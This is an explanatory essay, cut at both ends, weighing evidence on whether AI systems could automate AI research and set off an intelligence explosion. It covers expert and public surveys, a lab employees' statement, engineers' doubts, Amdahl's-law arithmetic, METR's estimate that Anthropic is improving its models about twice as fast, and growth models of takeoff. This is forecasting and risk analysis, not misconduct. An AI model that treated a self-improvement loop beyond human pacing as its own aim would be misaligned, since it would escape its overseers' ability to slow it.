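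The two groups also differ in how much they think about the question. All the frontier lab researchers said that they regularly discussed recursive improvement at work and that their leaders encouraged this. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers thought about the problem at all. So some academics who seem sceptical may just not have a considered view, as seemed true of many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys. Lab researchers, by contrast, can become very confident without learning much if they discuss the question every week with colleagues who agree with them. Field notes that the subject is getting more attention in universities, with a workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

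Selection and culture probably explain more of the disagreement about whether an explosion is possible, while experience inside the labs explains more of the disagreement about timing. This is a judgment that 25 interviews can't settle.

### Does the "certainty trough" fit?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed a different pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of guidance systems for nuclear missiles. The people who produced the estimates of missile accuracy knew how much guesswork had gone into them, and were fairly uncertain. Officials who supported the missile programmes and used the estimates without having produced them were much more confident. Outsiders, including people who preferred bombers, were very doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

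On a simple version of the idea, lab researchers should be less certain than anyone at one remove from them, yet they seem, if anything, more confident than the academics. But academics who favour other methods resemble MacKenzie's outsiders more than his officials, and he would expect outsiders to be doubtful. The people in the trough would be lab executives, salespeople, investors and perhaps enthusiastic users, and Field and colleagues interviewed hardly any of them.

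It is also unclear who counts as a maker. Lab researchers make models, but as of the interviews nobody had made a research process that improves itself without people. On that subject, lab researchers might be committed users of other people's estimates, such as METR's graph. The trough also concerns how sure people are, while Field and colleagues sorted people by what they expected. Someone who is certain that AI will stall is as deep in the trough as someone who is certain of an explosion.

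The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers at work, gave another reason for caution in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005). She argued that people who build models can become too attached to them, and that some scientists who work with observations see the models' weaknesses more clearly.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, describes the method in detail. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults, and 1,334 employees from every department answered an internal poll.

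| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Believe that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job | 5% of workers | over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
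| Median growth in US GDP in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth figures come from Anthropic's economic model, into which the team fed each person's answers. Nobody in either group forecast them directly.

The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so the gap doesn't come mainly from the public failing to notice today's models, and demonstrating the models to more people might not close it. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theory of the labour market. Anthropic staff do report much larger time savings, but the survey can't rule out selection, since people who expect AI to make Nobel-level discoveries may also be more eager to work there.

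The 39% figure for adults who expect a Nobel-level discovery leaves out those who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of adults, depending on the question. Including them would reduce the share to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. Public opinion may also be changing quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the figure rose from 39% to 44%.

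The comparison doesn't show how researchers at AI companies differ from academics, because the staff include recruiters and lawyers, and most American adults aren't professors. If Anthropic published the answers by department, they could still provide the missing test of the certainty trough. MacKenzie's pattern would have some support if people in sales were more confident than the people who train the models.

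### Are warnings better evidence than forecasts?

On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They mainly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the text Clark reprinted in a newsletter. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed. A copy of the list saved on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324.

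Such a warning might deserve more weight than a forecast if it harms the speaker's own interests. Courts have long applied similar reasoning. They usually exclude second-hand statements, but many make an exception when a statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

A statement is strong evidence only if people would be much less likely to make it when it is false. To use invented numbers, suppose a lab executive would predict automated research with 90% probability if it was close and 60% if it wasn't, because the prediction is good for business either way. A listener who thought there was a 20% chance that it was close should raise that to only about 27% after hearing the prediction. Now suppose an employee would sign a warning at personal risk with 30% probability if automation was close and 5% if it wasn't. That warning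 should move the same listener from 20% to 60%.

The signers probably did not risk much. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, published by The Decoder, points out that the statement calls only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing ahead alone although all would gain from holding back together. A lab in that position can have entirely selfish reasons to want every lab to slow down. Staff warnings that a company's product may soon be too powerful also do the company little harm.

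Still, a real slowdown would cost shareholders in these companies a lot of money, and some of the 267 who withheld their names may have thought signing was risky. So the statement is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than a prediction at a fundraising event, but considerably weaker evidence than it would be if the employers had opposed it.

Of the list's first 1,134 signatures, 533 came from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, compared with 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, which are much larger companies. The numbers would probably be less lopsided if access to advanced models were the main reason for signing. Recruitment, company culture and the employers' endorsements are likelier reasons. Because colleagues share these influences, a thousand signatures are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate judgments.

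The courts' exception helps to show that a speaker believed something, but people can sincerely hold a false belief and sacrifice a great deal for it. The signatories also committed themselves to less than the headlines suggested. They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that it was "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". An engineer who expects automated research to only double the speed of AI progress could sign that. OpenAI, in an endorsement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The statement is therefore evidence that people in the labs take automation seriously, but it is very weak evidence about how fast a takeoff would be.

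People who disagree with their own colleagues about the speed of change are more useful to listen to, because they have little to gain at work from saying so. Field and colleagues found one professor who sees no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work and one lab researcher who expects only gradual change.

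## What do software engineers doubt, and how widely is the doubt shared?

Tens of thousands of software engineers answer survey questions about AI every year, but the questions are about their tools and jobs. Nobody seems to have asked engineers and machine-learning researchers the same question about recursive self-improvement. The familiar claim that engineers doubt AI takeoff while researchers believe in it therefore rests on essays, comment threads and indirect measures, such as how much engineers trust their AI tools.

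### What engineers trust AI to do

Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its latest developer survey. A little under half of these people said how far they trust the output of AI tools at work:

| Answer (14,304 respondents) | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
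| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I don't use AI | 0.5% |

Only about one respondent in fifteen trusts AI with important decisions, so doubt about unsupervised AI is close to universal in this group. Stack Overflow reports a "huge increase" in the share with some trust in AI, from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, but it changed the answer options between the two surveys, and the 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks. An engineer who checks every line could have said in 2025 that she distrusted AI, and in 2026 that she trusted it when she could verify the output, without changing her mind. Favourable views of AI tools barely rose, from 60% in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) to 62% in 2026.

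Engineers are wary of AI but use it regularly. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), from JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, reports that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) summarises a survey of 7,258 web developers, who said that AI's share of their code had risen from 28% to 56% in a year.

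Software engineers mostly keep AI agents under supervision. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 1,100 people, 63% of whom rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), people who develop with AI mostly have it write code in areas they know (67%) or debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot the live systems that customers depend on.

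None of the Stack Overflow figures come from a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part and mostly hear about the survey through the site. Programmers who now ask an AI instead of Stack Overflow are presumably less likely to see it, which would make the respondents more sceptical than programmers in general. But people who love AI may be keener to answer questions about it, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

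The nearest these surveys come to a forecast is a question about jobs. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), with fewer than 200 answers to each question, found that 62% of practitioners disagreed that AI would replace their role within five years. About 21% saw a threat of complete automation, and 54% thought the job market might shrink. In Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), which 5,463 developers answered, 26% thought it likely that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. (Half of the respondents felt positive about AI and 39% negative, going by the survey's own counts. Its introduction gives 49% and 42%.)

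These answers reveal little about takeoff. AI could take over research at a few labs while insurers kept employing engineers to maintain thirty-year-old systems. It could also put most programmers out of work without inventing a better learning method. Balic (2025), in *Will Agents Replace Us?*, asked 130 people when AI would replace programmers. That question is at least about timing, but the answers reveal little about takeoff for the same reason.

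### A graph of 23 people

In *Predictions of AGI Takeoff Speed vs. Years Worked in Commercial Software* (2014), Brian Tomasik, who had spent four years as an engineer at Microsoft, plotted how fast well-known people expected takeoff to be against how long they had worked on commercial software. Those with more experience tended to expect a slower takeoff. The graph eventually included 23 people.

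Tomasik makes only modest claims for his comparison. He put it together in a few hours, mainly from people whose views he already knew, after a few striking examples led him to suspect a pattern. Some of the positions are guesses. He gave Bill Gates about 20 years of software experience, to allow for the time Gates spent running a business. He counted Elon Musk as expecting a fast takeoff because Musk expected human-level AI soon and worried about what would follow.

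Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI risk, raised further problems in *Inverse relationship between belief in foom and years worked* ("foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff). One looked up birth years and found that the younger people in the graph expected faster takeoffs. Older people tend to have more experience, so the graph can't show which of the two matters, if either does.

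Some individuals also go against the pattern. Richard Loosemore, who had written software for about three decades, expected a fast takeoff. He and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that once a human-level AI could understand its own design, there would be no good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, thought a sudden, unanticipated jump to superhuman AI was very unlikely.

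Even a much better version of this graph would not compare engineers with machine-learning researchers. Several of the people in it with little software experience were philosophers, physicists or writers on AI risk, such as Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Yudkowsky. When Müller and Bostrom polled AI experts, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years of reaching human level. Tomasik thought those experts leaned towards slow takeoff at least as much as the people in the graph. So a doubting engineer may well agree with the typical researcher and disagree mainly with researchers at frontier labs and people who write about AI risk for a living.

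The interviews with lab researchers and academics don't show how widely software engineers share the doubt either. Field and colleagues looked for people who worked at frontier labs or had published on recursive improvement at a leading venue, which rules out nearly everyone who builds software for a hospital or a bank.

### Brooks and the work that isn't typing

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote the classic version of the engineers' argument in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He separated the accidental difficulties of software, which come from tools such as clumsy programming languages and slow computers, from the essential ones. The essential difficulties come from working out exactly what a program should do, then designing and testing a large set of ideas that have to fit together.

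Brooks predicted that no single advance in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. Part of his reasoning was that removing all accidental difficulties can't produce a tenfold gain if they take up less than nine-tenths of the effort. He thought earlier inventions, such as high-level languages, had already removed most of these difficulties.

Brooks argues that the essential work stays hard because large programs contain few repeated parts, have to fit in with other people's systems and rules, and keep changing as their users want new things. He adds that nobody can draw a picture of a whole program, as an architect can of a building. Brooks considered AI as one candidate silver bullet. He expected expert systems, the fashionable AI of the time, to help mainly by giving inexperienced programmers the advice of good ones.

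Practitioners still make much the same argument. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* quotes Gergely Orosz, who writes a widely read newsletter for engineers, as saying that typing speed "has never been the bottleneck for software development". It also cites the consultancy Bain's estimate that writing and testing code takes up 25–35% of the whole process. Much of the rest is spent understanding what the customer wants, reviewing other people's code and sitting in meetings.

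Faros AI, an analytics company, found a pattern that fits this in data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more sets of changes. But the sets were 154% larger and took 91% longer to review, and the organisations' overall measures of delivery stayed flat. These teams may differ from others in many ways, so this isn't proof that AI caused the delays. Michael Truell, who runs the coding-tool company Cursor and has an incentive to play the problem down, acknowledges that for most teams "reviewing code looks the same as it did three years ago".

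The weak point in Brooks's argument is the assumption that people will do the essential work. His limit applies to a tool that makes programming less clumsy, but not to a system that can also decide what to build, design it and test it. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes coding agents that already check their own code and merge it, sometimes with almost no human review.

Laurie Voss, a co-founder of the software-package company npm, takes this further in a passage that Willison quotes. Voss expects the cost of reviewing, fixing and operating software to collapse, as the cost of writing it already has. Even under this bold forecast, people would still have to find out what users want, define it precisely and make it pleasant to use, which is roughly the work that Brooks thought was hardest.

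Brooks's argument may apply less to AI research than to most software work. A hospital's billing system has to satisfy doctors, insurers and three decades of regulations, and much of the work is finding out what the rules are. Someone who wants to train a model more efficiently can state the goal in one line, as getting the same test scores with less computing. The argument applies less to that kind of work than to research with a vague goal, such as making a model wise or trustworthy, or to deciding what is worth measuring.

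### Heusser's photocopier

Brooks was writing about software projects in general, but Heusser attacks the self-improvement loop directly. Heusser thinks models trained on the output of other models will get steadily worse, like a photocopy of a photocopy, because each copy keeps the flaws of the last one and adds some of its own. People now check and correct a model's answers during training, and Heusser asks how a model could determine whether its output is correct without them. Heusser also cites an Axios report that AI now produces about half of new web content, so models could be trained on other models' output even if nobody intends it.

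Language models can get worse when they are trained on the output of earlier models. In a 2024 Nature paper that Heusser cites, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on the previous version's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval building had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the team kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the models became only slightly worse.

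The photocopier comparison also leaves out testing, which lets programmers discard bad code. They can check whether code compiles and whether it runs faster than the old version. A model can write a hundred solutions, and the lab can train the next model on the ones that pass.

Heusser anticipates this reply and says that using other tools, or letting the AI generate its own checks, leads back to the photocopier problem. The objection is fair when the AI writes the checks, since a model that misinterprets a task will probably repeat the mistake in its tests. But it's a poor objection to compilers and stopwatches, because their results don't depend on the model's interpretation.

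Checks also make a big difference within a single long job. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. It will complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time. If tests catch nine in ten mistakes and the agent fixes them, it will succeed about 90% of the time. Engineers who say that errors compound are right, but how much this lowers the success rate depends on how many errors the tests catch.

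So the photocopier argument is strongest where nobody has a good test. No quick experiment can show whether a new line of research deserves two years of work. Designing new tests of AI calls for similar judgment, and models failed at it when METR had them try. If a lab let a model make such choices and then trained its successor to make them the same way, the successor could inherit bad judgment and nobody would notice for quite a while.

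Heusser's other argument is that training a frontier model costs several hundred million dollars, each generation costs much more than the last, and the gains shrink. As evidence that the gains shrink, Heusser cites a proof of "hard limits" on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. That proof, by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, covers only what a transformer can compute in a single pass. Models that write out their reasoning make many passes, and the proof does not show how much a model improves for an extra hundred million dollars. The expense is a more serious obstacle, at least to a loop that only produces bigger models. If AI found cheaper ways to train them, the cost could fall.

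### Which doubts would a better tool remove?

The surveys mostly measure doubt about present tools, which can fall quickly. According to Stack Overflow, the share of respondents who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% by April 2026. For security, the share fell from 56% to 44%.

DORA, a long-running research programme on how organisations deliver software, also revised its findings. In 2024 it found that teams that used more AI delivered slightly less, but in 2025 it found that they delivered more, though their releases were still less stable. *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026) attributes the later results to AI amplifying what a team is already like, so good teams gain and disorganised ones get more of their old problems.

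Some programmers changed their minds faster than that. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that coding agents had been little help in writing nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot. By January 2026 he was reporting that agents' share of his coding had risen from about 20% in November to about 80% in December. Karpathy is a researcher as well as a programmer, so his experience isn't typical of practitioners, but it shows how quickly a well-informed complaint about a tool can become outdated.

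However, in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

The 68% was hard to believe in the first place, so this may not be the disillusionment it looks like. Software.com monitored 250,000 developers and found that the median developer spends 52 minutes a day writing code, or a little over four hours a week. Most of a ten-hour saving would have to come from other work. People are also bad at estimating such savings. In a METR trial, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. After a year or two with agents, developers may also no longer remember how long things used to take.

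Doubts about the self-improvement loop are different, because they could remain even if coding agents became excellent. *An AI Skeptic's Case for Recursive Self-Improvement* grants that models will probably get better at programming and that this might speed up research. Its author still thinks that "we have no idea how far it'll go", let alone how fast. Favourable survey results about coding tools don't contradict that view.

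One of the programmers in the LessWrong thread made a subtler argument of this sort. Programmers soon build useful new techniques into their own tools, so by the time an AI approaches human level, they will already be using most of the techniques that make it good at software. The AI then has to outdo people who have AI, which is much harder than outdoing people who have only a text editor.

Another commenter replied that a human-level AI would keep the computer's existing advantages, such as an enormous working memory and the ability to check every line of a program without getting bored. Someone then pointed out that people can also hand boring jobs to software. This exchange is about ten years old, and engineers now routinely supervise agents, so a fully automated researcher would have to outperform an engineer working with agents. But this argument only works while the engineer adds something.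 If the agents spend most of the day waiting for a person to read their output, removing the person could make the work faster.

The programmer who made the argument about tools also objected to the idea that an AI would be good at software because it is made of software. People are made of DNA, the programmer argued, and that doesn't make them experts in genetic engineering. This was a good objection to Loosemore and Goertzel's argument as it stood. Models have since become very good at programming anyway, because companies trained them on a great deal of code. That doesn't settle whether they understand their own workings well enough to design a better learning method.

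### What an engineer sees and what a researcher sees

Experienced engineers have watched many demonstrations fail to become dependable products. The LessWrong programmer recalled regular news stories about tools that would let "anyone" build software, followed ten years later by paid work untangling the software built with them. Meanwhile, professionals had used better versions of the same tools to build much bigger systems, so their jobs never got easier. A researcher who sees a model pass a difficult test may not consider this history.

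For takeoff, however, AI doesn't have to be as dependable as a bank's software. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to a training method and five of them help. If a lab can test all 100 cheaply, it keeps the five and discards the rest. A bank couldn't run its payments with that failure rate. Engineers who judge AI by how often it fails at their own work could underestimate how useful it is to someone who can discard the failures.

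Roman Yampolskiy made this point less politely in a comment on Tomasik's graph, saying that Uber drivers either weren't worried about self-driving cars or had no idea what he was talking about. A reader in the LessWrong thread thought that software work shows engineers vividly how hard the problem is, while nobody has worked with a superhuman programmer. Another reader pointed out that this is an odd reason to call engineers biased, since they understand one of the two things that matter, the difficulty, and the people accusing them of bias may understand neither.

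Engineers' experience also applies inside the labs, because a large training run is a production system. It spreads across thousands of chips, runs for weeks and depends on a lot of old code. An unnoticed bug can make a bad idea look like a good one, and throwing away 95 failed experiments is easy only if somebody can tell that they failed. Most developers in the Stack Overflow survey don't use AI to run this sort of system.

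The engineers who keep AI training runs going would be unusually well placed to judge AI takeoff, since they know both how the models are improving and what breaks. Existing surveys don't separate them from other engineers. JetBrains, for example, counts both AI and machine-learning engineers and people who test websites as professional developers.

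## Does faster coding make AI research faster?

The engineers who keep training runs going and the researchers they work with spend only part of their time writing code. Time on a research project at an AI company also goes to choosing what to try and interpreting the results, to setting up experiments, watching them and fixing whatever breaks, and to waiting for busy chips or for a run that takes a week. AI speeds up these four activities by very different amounts, so two people can agree that it has transformed coding and still disagree about whether research is getting much faster.

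### What a tenfold speed-up buys

Amdahl's law follows from adding up the hours. If AI makes a fraction *p* of a project *s* times faster, that part shrinks to *p*/*s* and the rest still takes 1 − *p*, so the overall speed-up *S* is:

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose coding takes 40% of a project, running experiments 20%, choosing and interpreting them 30%, and waiting for compute 10%. (These shares are invented.)

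| Work that AI speeds up | Share of project | Overall speed-up if the work is ten times faster | Overall speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| Coding and running experiments | 60% | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Everything except waiting | 90% | 5.26 | 10 |

If coding becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes about one and a half times as fast, and even a perfect coding tool would add very little more. Choosing what to try then takes 47% of the project's time, up from 30%. If AI also makes choosing and running experiments ten times faster, the whole project becomes 5.3 times as fast, and more than half of the remaining time is spent waiting for compute. Engineers who say that typing was never the bottleneck are making the first part of this argument, that faster coding alone has a limited effect.

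The law assumes that people keep working on the same project. In practice, they do more of whatever has become easy, such as building a nicer chart or running a test that nobody would have bothered with before. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and value in a survey of people who use AI tools at work, since someone can do an extra task ten times faster even if it didn't need to be done.

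Researchers can also start a second project while the first one waits. That raises a lab's output without making any single project faster, but it works only while the lab has spare chips. If researchers submit ten times as many experiments to the same queue, waiting will take far more than 10% of the time.

### What the labs have measured

Code is the easiest output to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code as in earlier years, a figure Anthropic says is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports that by the third quarter, code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level and Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code. The baselines differ, but a jump of that size within months is a good reason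 not to treat lines of code as a measure of research.

Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast the following April. Faster training code shortens the wait for results, which is one way better coding could relieve a bottleneck other than coding itself. The gain on a lab's real training code is presumably much smaller, because engineers have already spent years optimising it.

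Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the figures but objected to what some readers inferred from them. He argues that people can delegate a task without automating it, and can automate many tasks without making progress faster. He cites software engineering as a precedent, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code and ship somewhat faster, but the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people to remain the bottleneck in the loosely defined work between tasks.

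*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Coding isn't always what AI does best, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models.

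As a rough estimate of how much time these success rates save, suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the whole task whenever the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, the average task takes the person 2.8 hours, only slightly less than without the agent. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, and at 79% it takes 1.1. Doubling a low success rate can therefore save much more time than reaching that rate did. But the rates cover only the tasks that staff chose to hand over. As agents improve, people probably give them harder tasks, which would make the improvement look smaller than it is.

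None of this tests research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to isolate it in *TasteVal* (October 2026). On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a person designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. By this measure, models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

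This result undermines the simplest use of Amdahl's law, in which waiting time is fixed. If a project has six weeks of work and four of waiting, doing the work instantly makes it only 2.5 times as fast. If better choices also cut the number of experiments needed by a factor of 2.3, the wait would fall to about 1.7 weeks, and the project would be almost six times as fast.

Eight tasks can't establish that much, though. The recruited experts may be weaker than a frontier lab's best researchers, and a short task rewards choices that produce results within the task. Deciding what a company should work on for the next two years is a different skill. Taste looks like a much less secure human advantage than it did in 2025, but no one has shown that models have the taste needed for long-range decisions.

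### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to measure the combined effect of these gains. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

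METR measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but did not mention that the estimate covers well-specified tasks and that METR is unsure how far it extends to messier work.

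METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

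Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Some of the missing evidence concerns bottlenecks, the point that most divides believers from sceptics. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public can't see METR's reasons for that conclusion.

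METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although the company gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

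These are reasons for care, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have pushed METR towards a higher number. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

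If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in three steps in a personal essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If each had contributed half of the old pace and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
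2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, and only labour speeds up, progress grows with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for the present is ten.

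Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. That is close to ten, but it isn't strong confirmation. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of estimating such things.

A tenfold speed-up also means that researchers think, read, write and hold meetings ten times faster, which is stranger than having a larger team. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same interpretation and judged even a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time of Mythos Preview.

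The economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, but a lab with faster researchers also has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that counting this extra compute cuts AI's share to below half. Counting it would also lower Cotra's estimate of the labour needed to triple the progress in methods. If experimental compute had risen to twice the level of its old trend, the estimate would fall from nine times the labour to 4.5 times.

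Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company hasn't published the amount. One could also say that AI caused the purchase, since the chips were worth buying only because researchers could use them. Whether the process needs more chips each time it repeats still matters a great deal for takeoff.

Faster coding does make AI research faster, but by much less than the increase in code. On these rough numbers, 45 times the code corresponds to perhaps ten times the research labour and twice the progress.

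### When does each doubling come sooner?

Doubling the pace of AI research would amount to an intelligence explosion only if the pace kept rising. With a fixed stock of chips, whether it kept rising would depend on two opposing effects.

If AI does all the research, software that runs twice as efficiently lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But the easy improvements tend to be found first, so the next doubling takes more work. Economists model this by making the growth rate of software quality *A* proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β, where *E* is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Under full automation, *E* is proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β).

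The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ divided by β. When *r* is above 1, each doubling of *A* increases research more than it increases the difficulty of the next doubling, so doublings come faster and faster, and when *r* is below 1, they slow down.

To see the size of the effect, set β to 1, so that each doubling makes the next one twice as hard. Research output then rises by a factor of 2^*r*, and the next doubling takes 2/2^*r*, or 2^(1 − *r*), times as long as the last. With *r* = 1.2 this is 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time. With *r* = 0.7 it is 1.23, so each takes about 23% more. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four go like this:

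| Doubling | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 5.2 | 6 | 7.4 |
| Third | 4.5 | 6 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 6 | 11.2 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 6 | 13.8 |
| Total | 23 months | 30 months | 47 months |

In the first column, the equation produces infinitely many doublings in less than four years. If the sceptics are right about *r*, as in the last column, progress keeps slowing, but software still becomes 32 times as good over four years.

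Estimates of *r* matter a great deal, but they are poor. The fullest recent account is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), which argues that an explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation but doesn't put a probability on one. Its 22 co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and two of the most eminent academics in machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Barto, so the split between labs and universities has prominent exceptions.

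Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth in published researchers with the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average these and calculate that after full automation each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

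But the 90% intervals around those three estimates are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1. Counting people who publish papers is also a crude way to measure research effort, especially as companies publish less.

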